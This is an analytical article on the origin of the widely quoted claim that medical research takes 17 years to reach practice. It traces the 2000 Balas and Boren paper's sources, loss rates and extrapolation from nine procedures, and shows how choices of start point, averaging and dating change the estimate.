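# The Seventeen-Year Estimate for Moving Medical Research into Practice: Where It Came From and What It Measures

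## What the seventeen-year claim says

The seventeen-year estimate holds that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice, meaning the ordinary treatment of patients. It comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a 2000 article by E. Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren of the University of Missouri's Center for Health Care Quality. They combined some small studies of publishing, indexing and expert advice with a rough extrapolation of how fast nine medical procedures had come into use. Researchers and funders still quote the estimate, mostly to argue that the process should be faster.

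People quote the claim in two forms. The shorter form gives only a time, as in the headline of a 2023 news feature in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, *It Takes an Average of 17 Years for Evidence to Change Practice*. The longer form adds a proportion. In *Making research relevant*, Green (2008) quotes the statement that it takes "17 years to turn 14 per cent of original research" into a benefit for patients, and calls it alarming.

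### A delay and a loss

The longer form of the claim combines two measurements. The 17 years is a time lag, the number of years between a stated starting event and a stated end event. The 14 percent is the share of research that remains after attrition, the loss of some research at each step. Neither number determines the other. For example, a field could put all of its research into practice and still take 40 years to do it.

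The length of a step is only loosely related to the share of studies lost in it. *Closing the chasm between research and practice* (Green, 2014) lists the steps separately. Only about three months pass between publication and indexing (when a database such as Medline files an article so that others can find it), but roughly 35 percent of the studies are lost. The last step, from guidelines and textbooks to actual use, takes 9.3 years, and by Green's account no studies are lost there because practitioners eventually adopt every recommended practice. Eventual adoption is more an assumption than a finding, since even mammography, the most widely used of the nine procedures in the 2000 paper, was at only 70.4 percent.

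The two numbers also measure different things: how long a treatment takes to reach patients, and how many individual studies never do. Suppose seven research teams each run a trial of the same drug. Six of the trials never reach doctors, and the seventh leads every hospital to adopt the drug. Then 14 percent of the research has reached patients, but no patient is missing a treatment. Doctors may well think too highly of the drug if it failed in the six missing trials, which is a real harm but a different one from patients going without treatment. So "only 14 percent of research reaches patients" does not mean that patients get only 14 percent of the useful treatments.

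### Why "bench to bedside" is the wrong label

Balas and Boren count the 17 years from the end of clinical research on patients to the point when half of the eligible patients receive the procedure. The figure is often described as the time from "bench to bedside", but it excludes the laboratory work, the animal experiments and the running of the trials.

Part of the trouble is vocabulary. As Woolf (2008), in *The Meaning of Translational Research and Why It Matters*, explains, "translational research" is the name of two quite separate activities. The first, T1 for short, turns laboratory findings into new treatments and gives them their first tests in humans. The second, T2, gets treatments to the people who should have them. A new drug is the end point of T1 and only the starting point of T2. "Bench to bedside" ordinarily refers to T1, whereas the 17 years is a T2 number. (The phrase is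 a poor fit even for T1, which stops well short of any bedside, as Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, remark.)

Later writers have nonetheless moved the starting point back to the laboratory, or to a word that most readers will take to mean the laboratory. *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* counts the 17 years from "a biomedical research discovery". The abstract of *FAST* (2022), a framework for measuring how quickly health innovations spread, counts them from "discovery". *Distinguishing between translational science and translational research in CTSA pilot studies* gives 17 to 23 years from the publication of a significant basic science discovery to its use in practice. Morris and colleagues give the same range for a much shorter part of the process, from the submission of a manuscript to use. Papers that cite the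 2000 article directly also differ. Among the recent examples that Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) reproduce in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, one starts from "research evidence" and another from "scientific discovery". In 2014 Green corrected the longer form of the claim by adding a word in square brackets, "original [clinical] research".

### The route of a treatment

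A new drug usually begins with a finding in cells or animals that a compound interferes with a mechanism driving a disease. For therapies that reach human studies, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* reports that the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to the first human study and 7 years to the first randomized trial.

In human trials, phase I mainly tests safety in a few people, phase II tests dosage and looks for early signs of benefit, and phase III compares the drug with the existing treatment or a placebo in a large group of randomly assigned patients. According to *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research*, a randomized trial takes about 5.5 years from the first enrollment to publication, and 7 or more from the grant application. If the results are good, the manufacturer asks a regulator for permission to sell the drug.

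Meanwhile the investigators write up the trial and send it to a journal. Green repeats the 2000 paper's estimates of about six months for acceptance and about another six for publication. A database then indexes the article along with many others. In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) counted more than 30,000 articles on clinical trials added to Medline in 2024, about 82 a day.

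Researchers conducting a systematic review search for every trial on a question and weigh them together. A standard search can return thousands of articles, most of them irrelevant, which people screen by hand. An expert panel then turns such reviews into a clinical guideline, a published set of recommendations for treating a condition. Many panels revise their guidelines only at intervals. After that, an insurer or health service may have to agree to pay for the treatment. Finally, the treatment enters routine use as individual doctors change what they do and patients accept it.

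Real histories are less orderly than this. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* found 49 therapies, 31 percent of those with a clinical trial, for which the first documented animal experiment came after the first human trial. Stages also overlap. In research on screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery), a first community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but a large randomized trial had already started in 1989. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) therefore counted that stage as the 5 years from the start of the study to the start of the trial, rather than the 7 years to the study's publication.

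### Where a clock can start and stop

A lag can start or end at any dated event on this route. Hanney and colleagues cut a list of nearly 200 candidate events to 11, preferring those with clear dates that were usually recorded. Their list runs from the submission of a research proposal to the point when the treatment "becomes standard practice". In between are events such as the first patient recruited, the main publication, patents, reviews, regulatory approval, the first routine use, the first guideline and the decision to pay. For standard practice, they noted only that it will vary by intervention.

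An invented heart drug shows how much the choice matters.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | A university laboratory reports that blocking a certain enzyme protects the hearts of rats |
| 1988 | The first human volunteers take a drug that blocks the enzyme |
| 1993 | Researchers apply for a grant to run a large randomized trial |
| 2000 | They publish the results: the drug saves lives |
| 2001 | The regulator approves it |
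| 2002 | A national guideline recommends it |
| 2010 | Half of the eligible patients take it |

Someone who studies guidelines will measure from 2000 to 2002 and report a lag of 2 years. Someone who studies prescribing will measure from the same publication until half of the patients have the drug, and report 10 years. A historian of the discovery will start from the work in rats and report 30. All three are right. The table also contains a 17-year interval, from the grant application in 1993 to half use in 2010. This does not confirm Balas and Boren's estimate, although a funder might well think it does. Seven of those years went on getting the trial funded, run and published, and Balas and Boren's 2000 paper leaves that time out.

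For real treatments, too, the lag depends on where the count starts. Borchert and colleagues traced 22 cancer treatments that German guidelines newly recommended between 2022 and 2024. The average time from the start of the first human trial to the recommendation was about 9 years. The average from publication of the trial results was 1.7 years when the recommendation rested on a phase III trial and 3 years when it rested on an earlier phase. The range is wider for tobacco control. Hanney and colleagues count 26 years from the first evidence that smoking causes ill health to the British ban on television advertising, and 54 years from the same evidence to a widespread advertising ban. They count 39 years from the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread bans on smoking.

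Naming the two events is sometimes not enough, because an event can have several dates. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years*, a plan for measuring the lag afresh, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) date publication from the earliest of the journal article, a preprint (a version the investigators post online before peer review) and the posting of results in a public trial registry. They end the measurement at a guideline recommendation, as a stand-in for use. They concede that doctors may ignore a guideline, and that marketing or medical education can bring a treatment into use without one.

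"Use" is the hardest of these terms to define because it is a matter of degree. The 2000 paper sets the threshold at 50 percent of eligible patients, and Balas and Boren ask whether that is enough to count as success. Retellings sometimes omit this qualification. *Overcoming challenges to dissemination and implementation of research findings in under-resourced countries* credits them with the claim that it takes 17 years to "fully integrate" results into practice, which has not yet happened in the invented history.

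### What an average leaves out

Even with both events fixed, lags differ from treatment to treatment, and a single figure has to summarize them. The usual choice is the mean, which is the sum of the lags divided by their number. The alternative is the median, the middle lag when all of them are put in order. The two are equal when the numbers are distributed symmetrically, but lags rarely are. Most cannot fall much below zero, while a few can last decades and raise the mean.

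If five treatments took 4, 5, 6, 10 and 60 years to reach practice, their mean lag would be 17 years, even though the median would be 6 and none of them took close to 17. Another five, with lags of 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 years, would have the same mean. A health minister would want to find out what went wrong with one treatment in the first case, but speed up the whole system in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of spread, such as the shortest and longest lags or the range that holds the middle half of the cases.

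*Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* gives a real distribution of this shape, the ages of the 4,407 papers cited in 22 cancer guidelines. The mean age was 8 years and the median was 6. Half of the papers were between 3 and 10 years old, and the oldest was 88.

The mean does have one technical advantage over the median for a figure made by adding steps together. If the same treatments go through every step, the means of the steps add up to the mean total, which is not generally true of medians. Suppose three treatments take 1, 1 and 10 years to pass through the first step and 10, 1 and 1 years to pass through the second, so their totals are 11, 2 and 11. The mean for each step is 4 and the mean total is 8. The median for each step is 1, but the median total is 11. Balas and Boren added estimates from separate studies of separate material, so they were not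 following the same treatments through every step. For the same reason, there is no list of treatments with individual lags from which anyone could calculate the spread around the 17 years.

Finally, a plain average of completed lags covers only the research that reached practice. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* reports a median of 10 years from first animal study to regulatory approval, but only 5 percent of the therapies were approved. Fewer than half reached even a human study, so there is no median time to approval for the whole group. Statisticians call the unapproved therapies censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped and only a minimum lag is known. Leaving them out makes the route look faster than it is. Alper and colleagues avoid the problem in their first sample by choosing 159 trial reports on anemia drugs for kidney patients that they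 already know reached a guideline. They acknowledge that this is not the typical situation and that later studies will have to account for trials that have not yet reached one.

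## The studies from 1982 to 1995 that supplied the parts

Balas and Boren drew a diagram of the route from original research to implementation. They took its delays and losses from seven earlier studies, except for the last delay, which they calculated themselves. Balas had led one of the seven, and Thomas Chalmers, an American physician who championed randomized trials, co-wrote two others. The subjects range from cocaine in pregnancy to the speed of library indexes. Only the study of advice on heart attacks was designed to compare what experts told doctors with what the trials had shown.

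### Trials that nobody submitted

The first loss in the diagram is the research that investigators never send to a journal, 18 percent of the total. (Green gave it as 17 percent in 2008 and 18 percent in 2014.) The figure comes from *Publication bias and clinical trials* (1987), by Dickersin, Chan and colleagues. According to the abstract, they asked 318 researchers who had published randomized trials whether they had also taken part in unpublished ones. The 156 who replied reported 1,041 published trials and 271 unpublished ones. Among the completed but unpublished trials with a known direction of result, 14 percent favored the new treatment, compared with 55 percent of the published trials. Journals had rejected few of the unpublished trials. In most cases the investigators had not written them up, because the results were negative or because they had lost interest.

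Those counts make the unpublished share 21 percent, but Balas and Boren give 18 percent and do not explain how they arrived at it. They may have left out unfinished trials, which would lower the share.

The sample is a bigger worry, because everyone Dickersin's team wrote to had published at least one trial and half of those contacted did not answer. The survey therefore could not reach investigators who publish nothing. Hetherington, Dickersin and colleagues (1989) later tried a similar approach on a far larger scale in *Retrospective and prospective identification of unpublished controlled trials*, writing to 42,000 obstetricians and pediatricians in 18 countries. They concluded that asking about unpublished trials after the fact would not solve the problem.

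A list of approved projects is a better starting point because it does not depend on anyone's memory or candor. Easterbrook, Berlin and colleagues (1991), in *Publication bias in clinical research*, used a list of the 487 projects that an Oxford ethics committee had approved between 1984 and 1987. By May 1990 their investigators had analyzed 285 of them and published 52 percent of those. The remaining 48 percent is not strictly comparable with Dickersin's 18 percent, since it includes any manuscripts that journals had rejected and any that were published later. Even so, 18 percent looks low as a general rate. There is much better evidence that negative results are less likely to reach a journal than there is for that figure. The James Lind Library, an online history of treatment testing, lists several surveys of authors and reviewers from the 1970s and 1980s that also suggest this bias.

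### Where the 46 percent came from

The diagram's second loss is 46 percent, between submission and acceptance. Its source has nothing to do with journals. Koren, Graham and colleagues (1989), in *Bias against the null hypothesis*, looked at the short summaries that researchers send to a conference when they want to present their work. The Toronto team took every such summary on cocaine in pregnancy and the health of the fetus that the Society of Pediatric Research received between 1980 and 1989. They called a summary positive if it reported harm from cocaine and negative if it reported none. The drug-information site Erowid reproduces the study's abstract, which gives these counts:

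| Result reported | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (harm) | 49 | 28 | 21 | 57% |
| Negative (no harm) | 9 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| All | 58 | 29 | 29 | 50% |

Balas and Boren do not show how they got 46 percent, but they almost certainly subtracted the 11 percent acceptance rate for negative summaries from the 57 percent rate for positive ones and entered the difference as a loss. The actual rejection rates were 43 percent for positive summaries, 89 percent for negative ones and 50 percent overall.

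The gap measures how strongly the conference favored positive results, not how much research it rejected. A conference that rejected 90 percent of positive summaries and 90 percent of negative ones would have a gap of zero. One that accepted every positive summary and 54 percent of the negative ones would have a gap of 46 points, but with Koren's mix of submissions it would reject only about 4 of the 58, or 7 percent.

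The true rejection rate in Koren's data happened to be 50 percent, so using the right number would change little. But a rejection rate does not measure how much research goes unpublished. A team can still send the full paper to a journal after a conference rejects its summary, and can try another journal if the first rejects its manuscript. Conference acceptance does not guarantee publication either. According to Vecchi, Belleudi and colleagues (2009), in *Does direction of results of abstracts submitted to scientific conferences*, only about 63 percent of the summaries presented at biomedical conferences later become full papers.

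The sample also included only nine negative summaries. If the conference had accepted two of them rather than one, the gap would have been 35 points.

The result is a poor basis for conclusions about medicine as a whole. The studies examined the harm cocaine does to the fetus, at a time of public alarm in the United States over "crack babies", and none of them tested a treatment that doctors could have adopted. They were also observational, so the researchers compared women who had used cocaine with women who had not, without random assignment. Easterbrook and colleagues found the preference for positive results mainly in observational and laboratory research, and saw no clear sign of it in randomized trials.

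Green attributes the 46 percent loss to weaknesses in sample size, statistical power and design, which would mean that the lost studies were the weaker ones. Koren's data suggest otherwise, because the negative studies tended to include more women and were more likely to have verified that the mothers had used cocaine. Koren and colleagues worried that the bias exaggerated the danger and led some women to end their pregnancies.

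### Months at the journal and the index

The two half-year delays at the journal, one before acceptance and one before publication, come from Kumar (1992). *Publication lag intervals* is a two-page article in the journal of the Association of Physicians of India. The regional medical index for South-East Asia lists it under India, with no abstract, and Balas and Boren do not say how many articles or journals Kumar examined.

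Half a year was a normal delay at the time. Carson and Wyatt (1983), in *Delays in the Literature of Medical Microbiology*, put the average interval from acceptance to publication in medicine at five months. Balas and Boren cite a study of the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica, where the same interval fell from 316 days in 1982 to 206 days in 1992. The delay has shrunk further now that journals post articles online before printing them. However, the dates printed on an article normally cover only its time at the journal that accepted it, so they leave out any time the manuscript spent being rejected elsewhere.

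The next delay, 0.3 years from publication to indexing, comes from Poyer's *Time lag in four indexing services* (1982), published in the librarians' journal *Special Libraries*. Balas and Boren report only its title and the number. In 1982 many doctors still looked up articles in printed indexes, which had to be delivered to the library first. Carson and Wyatt noted that journals and indexes might take much longer to arrive outside North America and Western Europe. Poyer's number is probably the most out of date in the diagram. It also matters the least, because cutting it to zero would take less than four months off the 17 years.

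### Published trials that went missing

Two more losses follow publication, one of 35 percent and one of 50 percent.

The 35 percent comes from *Methods of randomized controlled clinical trials in health services research* (Balas, Austin and colleagues, 1995). Health services research studies how care is organized, and its trials compare, for example, inpatient with outpatient treatment. According to Balas and Boren, the study analyzed the methods of a large sample of these trials and developed a score for their quality. They do not give the sample size or say what the 35 percent counted.

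It is hard to see how a study of this kind could measure a loss between publication and indexing, where the diagram puts it. Balas and his colleagues had found and read every trial in their sample. They could measure how many reports had poor methods or lacked important figures, and a strict reviewer might well exclude those reports, but a badly reported trial still goes into the database. There is also little reason to expect the same share of faults in drug trials, which have different methods and a longer tradition of randomization.

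The 50 percent does concern databases. Poynard and Conn (1985), in *The retrieval of randomized clinical trials in liver disease from the medical literature*, compared searching for trials by hand with searching MEDLARS, the US National Library of Medicine computer system from which Medline grew. Balas and Boren cite the paper for a loss of half, which they attribute to inconsistent indexing. A search for randomized trials will miss any that indexers did not label as randomized. Balas and Boren do not give the number of trials.

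This is a failure rate for one search method, in one specialty, in the early 1980s. Poynard and Conn knew the computer had missed trials because they had found those trials another way, so anyone willing to search by hand could find them too. A review team that uses several databases and checks the reference lists of the articles it finds will miss fewer. The finding was a useful warning to people who relied on a single computer search, but it does not show that half of all indexed research never reaches a review.

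Green also matches the reasons to the wrong figures, attributing the 35 percent to inconsistent indexing and the 46 percent to problems of size and design. Judging by what the studies were about, each reason belongs one step later, design with Balas's 35 percent and indexing with Poynard and Conn's 50 percent.

### What experts advised after heart attacks

The longest of the borrowed delays comes from the strongest of the seven studies. Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, asked whether the experts who wrote textbook chapters and review articles on heart attacks had kept up with the trials. According to their abstract, they collected the randomized trials of treatments meant to reduce deaths during or after a heart attack, every edition of the general medical textbooks and manuals in English, and review articles on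 treating heart attacks. Two of the researchers read the material, recorded what it recommended and settled disagreements by discussion.

They used cumulative meta-analysis to find when the evidence became sufficient. An ordinary meta-analysis pools the results of similar trials to get a more precise answer than any one of them can give. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the pooling each time a new trial appears. Suppose that in a first trial 10 of 100 patients die on the drug and 14 of 100 die without it. A difference of that size could easily be chance. If five more trials of the same size give the same result, the pooled deaths are 60 of 600 against 84 of 600. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pooled result after five trials falls just short of that threshold, so the evidence became sufficient on the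 date of the sixth trial.

A companion paper by Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, analyzed 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clot blocking a heart artery. The pooled reduction in deaths was already significant in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The other 25 trials, which enrolled more than 34,000 patients by 1988, mainly made the estimate more precise. The team also applied a similar approach to 14 other treatments.

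Drummond Rennie, who handled the Antman paper as an editor at JAMA, and the British researcher Iain Chalmers quote its main results in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. More than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific groups of patients, until 13 years after pooling could have shown that the drugs worked. Fourteen reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental seven years after the trials had established a reduction in deaths of about 20 percent. Chalmers later told a House of Lords committee that the Oxford Textbook of Medicine still described the benefit as unproven in 1987. The Sunday Times ran the story on its front page under the headline "Hundreds killed by doctors relying on outdated ...".

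How much of the 13 years was neglect is debatable. The starting date was set in hindsight, since nobody had pooled the trials in 1973 and few doctors would have trusted the result. Someone reading the trials one at a time would have seen small studies with mixed results and a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. The 13 years end in 1986, when an Italian trial with nearly 12,000 patients reported fewer deaths on streptokinase. The experts may have read the literature well and been waiting for a large trial. If so, the delay came from how people weighed evidence, and faster journals or better indexes would have done little to shorten it.

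Balas and Boren's diagram gives this step a range of 6 to 13 years. They attribute the 13 to clot-dissolving drugs. The six-year delay that Rennie and Chalmers quote is for antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, which stop new clots from forming, though people often assume that the 6 also refers to clot-dissolving drugs. More than half of the reviewers did not recommend antiplatelet drugs for routine use until 1986, 10 years after pooled trials could have shown that they worked and 6 years after someone published a meta-analysis.

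If that is where the 6 came from, the two ends of the range are measured from different events. Timed the same way as the clot-dissolving drugs, antiplatelet drugs took 10 years, and the range would be 10 to 13. This matters because Balas and Boren used the lower end. They write that evidence needs "a minimum of 6.3 years" to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, citing Poyer and Antman together. That figure fits Poyer's 0.3 plus 6.

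Heart attacks were also an unusually good subject for Antman's method because they are common, the trials counted deaths, and there were enough trials to pool. Most of medicine has too few trials to date the evidence this way. The study also describes expert advice before 1993, when researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organization that prepares systematic reviews and tries to keep them current. In 2009, Rennie and Chalmers thought that nobody had yet worked out how to keep them current. Still, Borchert and colleagues found delays of 1.7 and 3 years for recent German cancer guidelines, which suggests that 6 to 13 years is a poor guess for a field whose panels now search systematically.

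Antman and colleagues also found that several experts went on recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or might even cause them. One was lidocaine, which doctors gave to heart attack patients to prevent ventricular fibrillation. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm. In 14 randomized trials with about 9,000 patients, lidocaine cut the odds of fibrillation by roughly a third but did not save lives. The odds of an early death were about a third higher with lidocaine than without it, although that difference could have been chance.

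In 1989 Thomas Chalmers's group published a meta-analysis against the precautionary use of lidocaine, and the later review *Reconsiderations of the routine and preferential use of lidocaine* also found no established gain in survival. This case has no time lag to measure, because the lag should be counted from the first evidence of benefit, and no such evidence appeared. Doctors had adopted the drug without it, and putting expert opinion into practice faster would only have given lidocaine to more patients. As late as 2015, the Cochrane review *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction* described the evidence as out of date and the effect on deaths as considerably uncertain.

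## How the 2000 paper arrived at 17 years and 14 percent

In their diagram, Balas and Boren set four losses and five delays along one route from original research to use. Green redrew the diagram in 2008 and described each step. Green, Ottoson and colleagues (2009), in *Diffusion Theory and Knowledge Dissemination, Utilization, and Integration in Public Health*, went through the steps again, as did Green in 2014. Apart from some rounding and a small disagreement over the first loss, the accounts fit these values:

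| Step | Loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original research to submission | 18% | none given |
| Submission to acceptance | 46% | 0.5 years |
| Acceptance to publication | none | 0.6 years |
| Publication to indexing | 35% | 0.3 years |
| Indexing to reviews, guidelines and textbooks | 50% | 6 to 13 years |
| Reviews, guidelines and textbooks to use | none | 9.3 years |

### Multiplying the losses

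The running text of the 2000 paper includes the 17-year figure but not the 14 percent, which comes from combining the four losses in the diagram. Each loss is a percentage of what remains after the previous step, so the losses cannot simply be added. Green wrote in 2008 that the estimates came from "summing" the losses, but their sum is 149 percent.

Of every 1,000 finished studies, investigators never submit 18 percent, which leaves 820. Further losses of 46, 35 and 50 percent leave 443, then 288, then 144, or 14 percent. The accounts of 2008 and 2009 give the first loss as 17 percent, which would leave 14.6 percent. That rounds to 15, so 18 is probably the right reading. In 2014 Green also wrote that between 76 and 80 percent of findings are lost, which would leave 20 to 24 percent, but the four losses in the same passage still leave 14 percent.

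Multiplying the rates is correct if each one describes the research that survived the previous step. Following one set of studies from beginning to end produces rates of that kind. Balas and Boren took theirs from four unrelated collections, so they had to assume that research surviving one step would pass the next at the rate found in a different collection.

That assumption is doubtful for the last two losses. A trial report that describes its methods badly is the kind that an indexer might fail to label as randomized. If the half that Poynard and Conn's computer search missed included all of the 35 percent from Balas's study of trial methods, the two losses together would be 50 percent, and 221 of the 1,000 studies would get through. If no study fell into both groups, the combined loss would be 85 percent, and only 66 would get through. Nobody measured the overlap, so the same four numbers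 are compatible with anything from 7 to 22 percent.

The result also depends on which losses belong in the diagram. Replacing the 46 percent with the conference's actual rejection rate of 50 percent lowers the result only slightly, to 13 percent. But the 35 percent was probably a count of faults in published trials, and the diagram's 50 percent loss was a count of trials that a hand search could still find. Removing the 35 percent loss raises the share of research that survives to 22 percent, and removing both raises it to 44 percent.

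*Investigator initiated trials versus industry sponsored trials* shows what happens when researchers follow a single group instead. It tracked 691 trials from registration onward:

| Stage | Trials | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Published results in a journal or a registry | 576 | 83% |
| Published a journal article | 472 | 68% |
| Cited in a systematic review | 309 | 45% |
| Cited in a clinical guideline | 178 | 26% |

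The diagram's 14 percent is the share that reaches reviews, guidelines and textbooks, so the closest comparison is with the 45 percent in systematic reviews, which is about three times as much. Some of the other trials may have entered a review after the count ended, which would raise the share further. But these were registered trials from a later period, and people who register a trial may be more likely to finish and publish it than the average investigator in the 1980s. A guideline can also cite a trial without recommending the treatment. The comparison does not establish the right figure for 2000, but it does suggest that 14 percent poorly describes randomized trials since then.

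Balas and Boren also cite a different kind of percentage, the 53 percent of patients on the general medicine service of one university-affiliated hospital whose main treatment had been validated by randomized trials or reviews of them.

### Adding the delays

With the lower end of the 6-to-13-year range, the five delays add up to 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 6.0 + 9.3 = 16.7 years, which rounds to 17. The count starts when investigators submit a manuscript, so it leaves out the time they spend writing up their results. In a set of AIDS trials that Morris and colleagues list, the median time from completion to first submission was 1.4 years.

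Balas and Boren introduce the total with "Studies suggest that it takes an average of 17 years" and cite the seven studies. None of them measured how long a treatment took to reach ordinary practice. The wording has misled careful readers. Thomson and colleagues, who argue that people should stop quoting the figure, describe the 17 years as the average from several studies and then report 15.6 years as a separate result of Balas and Boren's own analysis. Both figures belong to one result, because the 15.6 years make up nearly all of the 17.

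### Nine procedures and one average speed

To get the 15.6 years, Balas and Boren chose nine procedures and found a landmark trial and a recent rate of use for each. They divided each rate by the number of years since the trial. The results averaged 3.2 percentage points a year. At that speed, a procedure that nobody was using when its trial came out would take 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years to reach half the patients.

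| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use | Year of the rate | Rise per year (points) | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% | 1997 | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% | 1989 | 1.1 | 45.0 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination (against a common cause of pneumonia) | 1977 | 35.6% | 1997 | 1.8 | 28.1 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% | 1997 | 2.4 | 20.8 |
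| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% | 1997 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% | 1997 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% | 1995 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Fecal occult blood test (for signs of bowel cancer) | 1986 | 17% | 1992 | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% | 1998 | 4.0 | 12.5 |

Balas and Boren print only the first three columns. The years in the fourth come from the sources in their reference list, and the last two columns are calculated by division. The nine rises average 3.19 points, so these are very likely the years they used. They seem to have rounded to 3.2 before dividing, since 3.19 gives 15.7 years. Some of the surveys must be a little older than the documents that report them, but this hardly affects the average, which stays at 3.2 if, for example, both vaccination rates are moved back two years.

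### Why the guideline delay cancels out

The 15.6 years run from the publication of a trial to half use, so they already include the time that reviews and textbooks take to catch up. Balas and Boren wanted a separate figure for the last step. They subtracted the 6.3 years for indexing (0.3) and expert advice (6), and were left with 9.3. Adding up the diagram then puts the 6.3 years back:

0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 6.0 + (15.6 − 6.3) = 1.1 + 15.6 = 16.7

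The total therefore doesn't depend on the 6.3-year figure. If Antman's team had found that experts took one year to recommend a treatment, the last step would have been 14.3 years and the total 16.7. If the experts had taken 20 years, the total would still have been 16.7, but the last step would have been minus 4.7 years, meaning that half of the patients had the treatment before the textbooks recommended it.

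Of the borrowed evidence, only Kumar's two-page article on journal delays affects the 17-year total, and it accounts for 1.1 years. The remaining 93 percent of the total comes from the table of nine procedures. Antman's study, the best of the seven, contributes nothing to the total, and neither does Poyer's. The four studies of losses concern the 14 percent instead.

This makes the figure hard to update one step at a time. Green reasonably assumed in 2014 that online publishing, better cataloguing and better reviews had made the early steps more efficient. But replacing the 6.3 years with the 1.7 years that Borchert and colleagues found for recent German guidelines would not cut the total to 12.1 years, because the last step is whatever remains of the 15.6 years. That step would grow to 13.9 years and the total would stay at 16.7. Only new figures on how many patients receive the treatments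 can change the total.

The 9.3 years is also a maximum, because it comes from subtracting 6.3 years, which Balas and Boren call a minimum, from a fixed total. With the upper end of Antman's range, the last step would take only 2.3 years. Yet Green and colleagues present nine years as the average.

Balas and Boren do give a guideline date for one procedure in the table, the eye exam. The American Diabetes Association published its eye care guidelines in 1988, seven years after the landmark trial, so the 6.3-year figure is about right here. But on their straight line, the eye exam would not reach half of the patients until about 2002, 14 years after the guideline.

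### The correction to 23 years

Morris and colleagues noticed that the diagram gives 6 to 13 years for expert advice while the total uses only the 6. In their 2011 review they therefore changed the estimate to a range of 17 to 23 years. (Adding the other seven years to 16.7 actually gives 23.7, so 24 would have been closer.)

Their correction is wrong because nobody measured the 9.3 years independently. It is a remainder, so a longer wait for expert advice makes it shorter. Using 13 years throughout gives 1.1 + 13.3 + 2.3, which is still 16.7. The upper end of the 2011 range counts the same seven years twice, once as waiting for the experts and once as waiting for doctors to follow them.

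Morris and colleagues also object that people add together averages from studies of different topics, so an error in one average carries into the total. This is a good objection to the 14 percent, but the 17 years involve very little adding. Nearly all of that figure depends on a single extrapolation, and the rest of the diagram makes it look better supported than it is.

### Averaging speeds and averaging times

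Balas and Boren calculated their "average of 17 years" by averaging the procedures' speeds, although the phrase suggests that they averaged the times. The two methods give different answers. Suppose one car drives 100 kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour and another drives the same distance at 25. They take one hour and four hours, an average of 2.5. A car traveling at the average of their speeds, 62.5 kilometers an hour, would take only 1.6 hours, because averaging speeds gives the fast car more influence.

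Individually, the nine procedures take between 8.5 and 45 years to reach half use, with a mean of 20.2 years and a median of 17.6. Adding the 1.1 years at the journal to the mean would have given an estimate of 21 years instead of 17. Averaging speeds is a legitimate way to find how far a typical procedure moves in a year, but most people who quote the figure want to know how long the wait is.

Some of the dates are also open to question. The table dates the landmark trial of diabetic foot care to 1993, but the article it cites, on preventing amputation through patient education, appeared in 1989. Using 1989 nearly halves the calculated speed of adoption for foot care and raises the overall estimate from 15.6 years to 16.7.

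The clot-dissolving drugs have the opposite problem. The paper counts from a European trial of 1971 and takes its 20 percent rate of use from a 1989 press release from the US Food and Drug Administration. The large Italian trial that persuaded many experts came out only three years before that, in 1986. A straight line from zero in 1971 to 20 percent in 1989 would not reach half of the patients until 2016. Counting from 1986 makes the drugs the fastest of the nine procedures to spread instead of the slowest.

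| Calculation | Years from trial to half use | With 1.1 years at the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren's own | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Foot care trial dated 1989 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs counted from 1986 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs left out | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| Cholesterol screening left out | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| Median of the nine times | 17.6 | 18.7 |
| Mean of the nine times | 20.2 | 21.3 |

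These are all ordinary changes, and they produce estimates from about 14 to 21 years without altering the method's main assumptions.

### Starting from zero

Balas and Boren assume that nobody used a procedure when its landmark trial was published, which is wrong for flu vaccination. The trial they cite compared live vaccines with killed ones, so flu vaccines already existed, and the US Surgeon General had recommended yearly vaccination for older people in 1960. Beta blockers had been sold for other heart conditions since the 1960s.

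The mammography article has "Ten- to fourteen-year effect" in its title, which strongly suggests that 1982 was not the starting point. The trial had started in New York in 1963, and in 1971 its investigators first reported fewer deaths from breast cancer. By the late 1970s the American Cancer Society was recommending mammograms for some women. Counting from 1971 raises mammography's time to half use from 10.7 years to 18.5. Correcting the foot care date as well raises the average for all nine procedures from 15.6 years to 18.

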